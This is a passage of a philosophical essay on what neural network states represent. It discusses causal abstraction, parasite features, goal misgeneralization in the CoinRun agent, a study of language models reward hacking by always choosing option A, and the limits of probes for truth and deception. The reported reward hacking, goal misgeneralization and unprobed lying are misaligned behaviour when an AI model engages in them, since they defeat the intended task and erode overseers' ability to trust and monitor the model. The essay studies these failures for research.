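A rotation is a modest adjustment. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible mapping, however complicated. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The assumptions are that:

1. it is possible to list the inputs, even if the list is infinite;
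2. different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
3. some activations in each layer would lead to each possible output;
4. the steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers in the right order; and
5. the network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions help to explain the result. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from them and compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have. It can then specify activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The mapping does the computing, and the network does little more than store the input and produce an output. This raises again the old worry that a rock or a wall might count as running any program.

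Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models. The models read a short text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm works out whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the right name. To test whether a model followed this algorithm, they took part of its activations from a text with one order and inserted them while it processed another text. They measured how often the model's answer then agreed with the algorithm's.

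Models with random weights, which cannot do the task, reached 100% agreement under a complicated mapping. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. But an eight-layer mapping gave nearly perfect agreement before training began and throughout it. Linear mappings, which include rotations, came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained model. In a separate experiment on a three-layer network with random weights, complicated mappings reached over 80% agreement on the task of comparing two pairs.

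These percentages come from inputs held back from training, so the mappings had not just memorised examples. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that researchers can find a suitable mapping in practice. For one algorithm, which began by copying the first input, agreement stayed at about 50% even with complicated mappings.

The linear result for the trained model is fairly good evidence that some direction in its middle layer controls which name comes next. This conclusion is only about a vehicle. To say that the direction represents the order of the names, we also need to know how it is connected with the text. To say that it represents who received the mango, we would need a connection between the text and an actual event, and presumably no such event took place.

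Restricting the mappings to linear ones doesn't remove every problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding to a language model a unit that registers the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. The model also has a direction that controls whether it writes "is" or "are". A linear mapping can treat the diagonal between the unit and this direction as a single feature.

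Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "man" gives −1 for gender and −0.5 for number, "woman" gives +1 and −0.5, and the model writes "are" whenever the number value is positive. If we give "man" the value that "woman" has along the diagonal, both coordinates rise by 1, to 0 and +0.5, and the model writes "are". The model doesn't use gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, but this result makes it look as though it does. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. They found such features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings slightly more flexible than rotations.

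Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an explanation is faithful only if its intermediate steps, as well as its outputs, match the network's own. An example from Geiger and colleagues shows why this might matter. In a second circuit for the task of comparing two pairs, one component checks whether the shapes match and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No component checks the faces, but we can work out whether they match from the other two results. The second circuit therefore implements the first under a suitable translation. Under that translation, however, setting B1 to 1 in the first circuit corresponds to rewiring the second so that its final answer depends only on the faces.

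Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the second circuit implements the first, and even that Sutter's networks implement the algorithms they match, because we can use the mappings to control these systems. But they don't think every such implementation is a good explanation. They prefer mappings that use vehicles "native to how the system works", because these are more likely to help predict what the system does with new inputs.

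### What a label is about

Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside a network is the right way to find out what its states mean. It does work for some programs. If a program tries to divide 5009 by every smaller number from 2 upwards, fails each time, and reports that 5009 is prime, we can see from its steps why the report means that. But we can't find such an explanation in SmartCredit's weights or in the connections in a human brain. They conclude that in both cases content depends partly on history, surroundings and society. They compare researchers who search a network for meaning to someone who studies the molecules in a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable.

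Cappelen and Dever also think existing externalist theories are too closely tied to humans. For example, a person's visual experience might represent a snake partly because snakes threatened our ancestors, but SmartCredit has no ancestors. They want to make these theories more abstract, and to choose the version that would give people interpreting an AI system the most knowledge.

If they are right, nobody can work out the label "France" from the activations alone. But researchers can still use patching to learn what a vehicle does. The comparison with money recalls the original problem, since Fodor's vending machine was not affected by where its coins came from.

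Twins are also easier to produce with neural networks than with people, because anyone can copy the weights. Suppose a bank uses SmartCredit to assess loans, and a dating site uses a copy to assess how reliable its members are. Both copies produce the same number from the same input. If content depends on training, their outputs also have the same content, but if it depends on present use, one output is about credit and the other about character.

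Another possibility is that a language model's features are only about text. Williams and colleagues leave open whether these models represent causal facts about the world or only the grammar and distribution of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) are much more sceptical in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, their intention determines whether they mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no suitable intentions. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), so any implicit beliefs it has are only about which tokens tend to go together.

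One argument is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whatever the word means. The initial numbers are the same, but later layers revise them using the surrounding words, so the activations can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Another argument is that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it detects which of these its numbers encode. But that is just how local computation works, and the same objection would apply equally to neurons. Fodor's computer had no way to detect whether its blocks were real, but it doesn't follow that no system computing this way has thoughts about blocks.

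Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss a reply by Mandelkern and Linzen, who note that the words in the training text already had meanings. Someone who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still use the name to talk about him, so perhaps a model can too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer, following Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name takes an intention to use it as others do. Someone who calls a pet aardvark "Napoleon" lacks that intention, and so is not talking about the emperor. This dispute is about what a model's outputs mean, however, and a feature might carry information about France and help produce the answer "Paris" even if the model asserts nothing.

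In a variation on Twin Earth, the two planets have exactly the same writings from before 1750, and engineers on each planet train a model on them, using the same starting weights and procedure. The models will end up exactly alike, which Oscar and his counterpart could not be. A feature that is active for "water" is connected through the writers with H2O on one planet and with XYZ on the other. The models differ in content if the feature is about the liquid, but not if it is about the word, as the text-only view holds. On that view, this pair of twins raises no problem.

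But even the text-only view makes content depend on something outside the model. Someone could type the same weights into a computer without training the model on any text. On many theories, that model's features would not yet be about words, although it would continue every sentence the same way the trained model does.

### Training as recruitment

Dretske's account fits neural networks better than it fits the sorters, because training strengthens connections without anyone having to notice what a unit indicates. Suppose a unit with activation *x* contributes *wx* to the output, where *w* is the weight of its connection and the correct output is *t*. If training reduces the squared error (*t* − *wx*)², each step changes the weight by:

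Δ*w* = 2*r*(*t* − *wx*)*x*

The small number *r* controls the step size. If *x* = 1, *t* = 1, *w* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1, the weight increases by 0.16, to 0.36. If *x* = 0, the weight doesn't change. So a unit with positive activations gains influence if it tends to be active when the output is too low. This is close to what Dretske meant by recruiting an internal state because of what it indicates.

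Cappelen and Dever say that with different training data, SmartCredit could have become a program for assessing people's politics or guessing their favourite films. Its training is therefore a structuring cause. The training explains why a certain pattern of activations lowers Lucie's score, while the current weights show only that it does.

It is less clear what the recruited units are about. In SmartCredit's training, *t* is the score that a human assessor gave to an old case, not a record of whether the customer repaid the loan. If the assessors had unfairly marked down everyone from a certain district, a unit that tracked the district would still have gained influence. When a language model is trained this way, the correct output is the next token in a text, so recruitment most directly supports a label about text.

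The world affects training less directly, through the text people write. If the capital of France were Lyon, people would have written different sentences and training would have produced different weights. The label "France" therefore helps explain the weights in a similar way to how "bruised" helps explain the sorter's threshold. But texts from before 1750 would have been the same whether the lakes contained H2O or XYZ, so that difference cannot help explain the weights. Ludwig's objection about timing also applies, since training recruited the units because of their correlations, before the units had acquired their functions.

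A network whose weights were copied by hand has no training history of its own, so it raises the same difficulty as a sorter assembled by lightning. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, suggest that Shea's theory can help because it lets a system without a history acquire contents as it learns from feedback. Many deployed networks have a training history, so the difficulty is less serious for them than for imaginary duplicates.

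### One label, many vehicles

A feature's label might also serve as a program explanation. If a model represented the country in the question as France, that might ensure that it had some vehicle or other that would produce the answer "Paris".

A label based only on what activates a feature doesn't ensure that the feature affects what the network does. Sutter, Yao and colleagues distinguish a feature's input side, which determines its value for each input, from its output side, which is its effect on the network's behavior. The unit that registered gender did so perfectly but had no such effect. A better label would cover both sides, for example "active when a text mentions France, and makes the model more likely to give answers about France". In suitable models, this does ensure that something leads to "Paris". But the way the model handles words is enough to ensure it, and adding that the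 words are about a country in Europe makes the answer no more certain.

Proportionality gives a better reason to use labels. Networks that start from different random weights can store the same information in different directions, so an exact list of activations would include too much detail. Landau and Keren discuss work by Huh and colleagues, who compared models by checking whether they represented the same pairs of inputs as similar. Larger and more capable models matched more closely, even when one processed images and the other text. Huh and colleagues suggested that such models are converging on the structure of reality. But in 2026 Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models also provide more opportunities for accidental matches. After they corrected for this, many of the similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

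The remaining similarities make it more plausible that one label can apply to vehicles in several networks, but they don't determine what the label should be. For example, two models might arrange city names in the same way because of where the cities are, or because of how people write about them.

A related problem is how finely to divide one network. A sparse autoencoder may find one broad feature or several narrower ones, depending on its settings. Williams and colleagues doubt that there must be a single correct division, and think the best choice depends on whether researchers want to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Proportionality offers a rough guide. If changing a feature for France has the same kind of effect on answers about its capital, currency and language, separate features for each would add unnecessary detail. But if the change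 affects only the answer about the capital, the label "France" is too broad.

Researchers can make these choices by testing vehicles, without deciding whether the features are about a country or a word. An engineer who wants a model to stop answering "Paris" needs to know only which activations to change. But explaining why the model is usually right about capitals requires mentioning how its training texts relate to real countries.

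## Predicting behaviour outside the training conditions

A correct explanation of why a system has done well so far may not show that it is about to do badly. Suppose the peach orchard plants a new variety with shiny skin, and 60 of every 100 sound peaches now read above 0.6, up from 10. The readings for bruised peaches stay the same. If the sensor measures 100 of each, the sorter rejects 90 of the bruised peaches but keeps only 40 of the sound ones. It sorts 130 of the 200 correctly, so its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 65%.

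The machine's threshold is still 0.6, and on theories that tie content to history, H still means "bruised". This content lets the grower describe the problem, which is that the machine now mistakes 60 sound peaches for bruised ones instead of ten. But a grower who knew only that the machine detects bruising could not have predicted this increase. If the new variety had given the same readings as the old one, H would still have meant "bruised" and the accuracy would have stayed at 90%.

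The new peaches are *off the training distribution*, meaning that conditions differ systematically from those in which the workers tuned the machine. People often want to use content to predict behaviour in such conditions. Someone who says a program is "trying to get the coin" is usually predicting what it will do when the coin is somewhere new.

### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested a prediction of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Their agent played CoinRun, a simple video game. It started at the left of each level and had to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward was 10 for reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand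 end, next to a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent kept its skills in the new conditions but pursued the wrong goal.

"Seeks the coin" and "seeks the end" fit the training record equally well. In all 100,000 levels, an agent that reached the end also reached the coin, so the two goals always earned the same reward. Another million levels of the same kind would not have distinguished them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this more precise by considering the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. The risk of misgeneralization is greatest when this share is close to zero in training and close to one afterwards.

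Including a few distinguishing levels in training can greatly change an agent's behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

The agent's score is a poor guide to its goal, because an agent can get the coin without aiming for it. In another repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, since the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent did not seek the coin out, and it kept moving right after passing it.

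"Seeks the end" turned out to be ambiguous too. The agent might have been trying to reach the wall or just to move right, and ordinary levels don't distinguish these either. So Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which supports "moves right". But the network also had a part called the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic is therefore better described in terms of the wall, even though "moves right" fits the part that chooses the moves. Williams and colleagues recommend this sort of test, which uses edge cases and patterns of breakdown to find out what mechanism a network uses.

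A historical theory of content might still say that the agent's internal states represent the coin, because reaching the coin earned the reward. Running to an empty corner would then be a mistake about where the coin was. Someone who goes by present behaviour would say that the agent correctly represents the direction "right" and was never pursuing coins. Both descriptions are fairly natural, but the researchers could not have used either to predict what the agent would do once they moved the coin.

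### The same problem in language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of the coin experiment for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained models on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A, so a model earned the same reward whether it solved the problem or just chose A.

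The models then answered 135 new questions with the correct answers shuffled. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept their high accuracy under the same training. All these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so it is hard to know how the best models would respond.

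Some of the models still solved the problems but chose the wrong letter. Qwen2.5-3B did this on 19% of the questions according to a check for the right number in its written reasoning, and on 66% according to another language model that judged the reasoning. Such a model may well represent the correct answer, since its reasoning arrives at that answer, but this would be a bad basis for predicting which letter it chooses.

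In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced an even sharper failure. They trained a small model to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered questions marked "Distribution: A" and refused those marked "Distribution: B", and Bob did the reverse. Apart from these labels, the questions were the same. After further training on the A questions alone, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions.

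Because the researchers built the model to fail, its behaviour isn't evidence of how often ordinary training leads to such failures. But it shows that a model can fail to answer a question even when it has learned the answer and the question is about exactly the same thing as before.

The paper also contains some mathematics that applies to the coin. Suppose an agent follows policy *i* with probability *w*ᵢ, and that this probability is proportional to e raised to the power of a number ηᵢ. If *r*ᵢ is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and *R* is the average over all the policies, training by gradient ascent changes ηᵢ at the rate:

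*w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*)

An agent might start out seeking the end with probability 0.5, seeking the coin with probability 0.3 and wandering about with probability 0.2. The first two policies earn 10 and wandering earns nothing, so *R* is 8. The rates are 0.5 × 2 = 1 for seeking the end, 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for seeking the coin and 0.2 × (−8) = −1.6 for wandering. Seeking the end increases more than seeking the coin, although they earn the same reward, because the agent already did it more often. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in their idealised model, policies that earn less than the best always die out and an initial lead among the best ones grows. So to predict which goal such an agent will end up with, we need to know both what it was inclined to do before training and what training rewarded.

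### What history can forecast

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict agents' choices from their training history alone. They trained agents to search a maze for an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them to find a second object. They tested each of 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

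Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together. But their choices fitted a simple rule fairly well. Each object gets a score, and the probability that an agent prefers A to B is:

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For example, if a red cross scores one point more than a blue cross, the agent prefers the red one about 73% of the time. For agents trained without a distracting object in the maze, scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

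To predict the scores, Brown and Young simulated how ten numbers would change during each agent's training, using 57 settings shared by all agents. The networks had 4.8 million parameters. The method predicted choices better than the simpler alternatives they tried, and when fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also worked on agents with two. Agents often continued to value features of their first goal after training had moved on to another. However, a version of the method that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well.

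These results support the view that history is useful for prediction. We can use Dretske's structuring causes to predict what a system will do as well as to explain how it came to do it. But as with the sorters, an agent's history affects its choices only through its present state.

Knowing what each agent had been trained to find was also not enough to predict its behaviour. Even if a historical theory implies that some state of an agent represents red crosses, we still don't know whether the agent will prefer a blue cross or a red ring. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour. But Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to find a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young could make good predictions because their 57 settings included how much each feature mattered to networks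 like theirs. They had to learn this from the networks' behaviour.

### The case for content

Geiger and colleagues want explanations that cite representations to help predict new cases, since we usually see only a small sample of what a system can do, and most tasks go well beyond the examples anyone has tested. We may also want to know how the system will respond to further training.

They cite a 2007 paper by Shea for a stronger view, that we are justified in saying a system represents something only if the representation is pivotal to how the system generalises. They find this sensible, at least for someone who wants to predict new cases. In the coin experiment, for instance, a probe might find the coin's position in the agent's activations, but we could say that the agent represents the position only if that information affected how it handled new levels.

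Geiger and colleagues illustrate their view with the task of comparing two shapes and two faces. Suppose we think a child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. If the child can also tell "up" from "down", we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, because the same comparison will work for them. If the child fails, we should conclude that the internal state represented, at best, sameness within a limited range of things.

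This example shows what content can add to a record of past correlations. If the child's state represents sameness, the child should also be able to compare arrows, which doesn't follow from a list of the faces the child has compared correctly. But people can easily revise a content attribution to fit a failed prediction. If the child fails with arrows, they can say the state meant "same face" all along, just as they can change "seeks the coin" to "seeks the end". A content attribution is therefore useful for prediction only if someone commits to it before the test.

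However, the example gives little support to the relevance of *broad* content. Twins could represent sameness equally well, whatever liquids or fruits surround them. The child's success with arrows also depends on whether information about the arrows reaches the vehicle that compared the faces in a form it can use.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide the most direct evidence that looking inside a network can help with unfamiliar inputs. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks:

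- judging whether a price lies between two others
- finding the name that a sentence doesn't repeat
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books

For each task they then changed the inputs in two ways that should not have affected the right answer. For example, they replaced the dollar sign with another currency sign, or used Chinese names instead of American ones. The model became less accurate each time. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 91% with the new currency sign, and from 98% to 71% when the researchers reworded the task about names.

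One existing method predicts mistakes from the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its own output. Another trains a probe on activations from answers already marked right or wrong. The main new method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts from the steps the model normally uses to solve the task. In the price task, one step checks that the item costs more than the lower limit, and another checks that it costs less than the upper limit. Earlier work using causal abstraction found vehicles for these steps.

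Suppose the model answers "yes" to a question in the new currency. If it used its normal method, the vehicle for the lower limit should carry the result "more than the limit". The researchers copy that vehicle's activations into runs on old questions. If an old item's price was below the lower limit, and so also below the upper one, the answer should change from "no" to "yes". If the answers usually change as expected, the model probably used its normal method on the new question, and the researchers predict that its answer is right.

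The researchers scored each method by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are some of the results on changed inputs, using the best version of the confidence method and of counterfactual simulation:

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
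|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, Chinese instead of American | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, extra misleading option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings, and its average score was about 14% better than that of earlier methods. On ordinary inputs in the price task, however, it scored 0.91 and the probe scored 0.96.

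This is strong evidence that finding the right vehicles helps with prediction. But Huang and colleagues found that some vehicles in early layers were poor predictors even though they strongly affected the answer, probably because the model computed them easily whether or not it went on to answer correctly.

It is much harder to credit the improvement to broad content. Counterfactual simulation only copies activations and compares outputs, so it would get the same scores for a twin network that received the same inputs but checked temperatures instead of prices.

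Whether an answer is correct depends on the outside world. If Suriname handed one of its cities to a neighbour tomorrow, the model would still answer "Suriname" when asked which country the city is in. Its activations would be the same as today, so the method would still predict a correct answer. The method can detect that the model is answering in its usual way, which has been right for the cities in the researchers' dataset. Its predictions therefore depend on a correlation between the model's states and real countries, which can fail without any change inside the model.

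Thinking about content probably helped the researchers in another way. They understood that the task was to compare numbers, so they could expect a new currency sign to be irrelevant. Egan's account of content as a gloss would explain this benefit well. But they only needed to understand the task, which they could have done without any view about what the model's states represented.

### Probes for truth and deception

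Probes take little compute to run, and a reliable probe for truth or deception would be very useful, but the results for correctness probes suggest some caution. In Huang and colleagues' price task, a probe that scored 0.96 on ordinary inputs fell to 0.63 with the new currency sign, but only to 0.84 with typing errors. In the task about names, a probe fell from 0.82 to 0.61 with Chinese names, and did no better than guessing after the rewording. Even a probe trained on activations from the vehicles known to matter in the price task fell from 0.96 to 0.69.

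The training data for these probes supported the label "the model represents its answer as right", but it also supported others, such as "the prompt looks like the ones this model usually gets right". The same problem arises for a deception probe if all the lies in its training data are ones that researchers told the model to tell. "The model is lying" and "the model is following an instruction to say something false" then fit the data equally well, just as the coin and the end of the level did. The probe might score almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind but miss lies the model tells without being instructed to.

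A model can also give a wrong answer without deceiving anyone, so the scores for correctness probes are only indirect evidence about probes for deception. The coin experiment suggests that it would be sensible to include some training examples where the two labels differ. If randomly placing the coin in 2% of training examples was enough to change what an agent pursued, a modest number of uninstructed lies might change what a probe detects, although they would be harder to collect than the coin examples.

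### Separating vehicles from broad content

Researchers can sometimes learn what a system will do in new conditions by intervening on it in the old ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a language model that moved around a grid towards a goal. The model's activations encoded a rough map with its own position and the goal's, and its moves were broadly consistent with this map. If someone overwrote the encoded position of the goal and the model headed for the new position, we could expect it to follow a goal that had really moved, as long as its map was updated to match. A similar test on the coin agent might have exposed the problem before anyone moved a coin. However, these tests still concern the vehicles of content, which are the internal states that carry it.

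To find out whether broad content adds anything, we could compare people who have different information. Suppose three forecasters have to predict how often a network will succeed in new conditions:

- Ann has the network's weights, the results of interventions on it and a sample of the new inputs, each with the right answer.
- Ben has everything Ann has, and also a full record of the network's training, including how its states were correlated with the world.
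- Cara has everything Ben has, and also a list of what the states represent, drawn up in advance from a particular theory of content.

If Ben predicts better than Ann, history is useful for prediction. Brown and Young's results suggest that he might do so, especially if the weights are hard to interpret or the sample is small. There is reason to credit content itself only if Cara predicts better than Ben.

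Cara would have no advantage in forecasts about twins, since the peach sorter and the plum sorter would do equally well on the shiny peaches, whatever H means in each. She could still do better than Ben with ordinary networks. But if the theory of content is like Dretske's or Shea's, the training record and the facts about the network already determine what its states represent, so Ben could work out Cara's list himself, given enough time. Any advantage Cara had would then come from getting the same information in a more convenient form, which might matter a great deal to someone who has to decide quickly whether to switch the network off.
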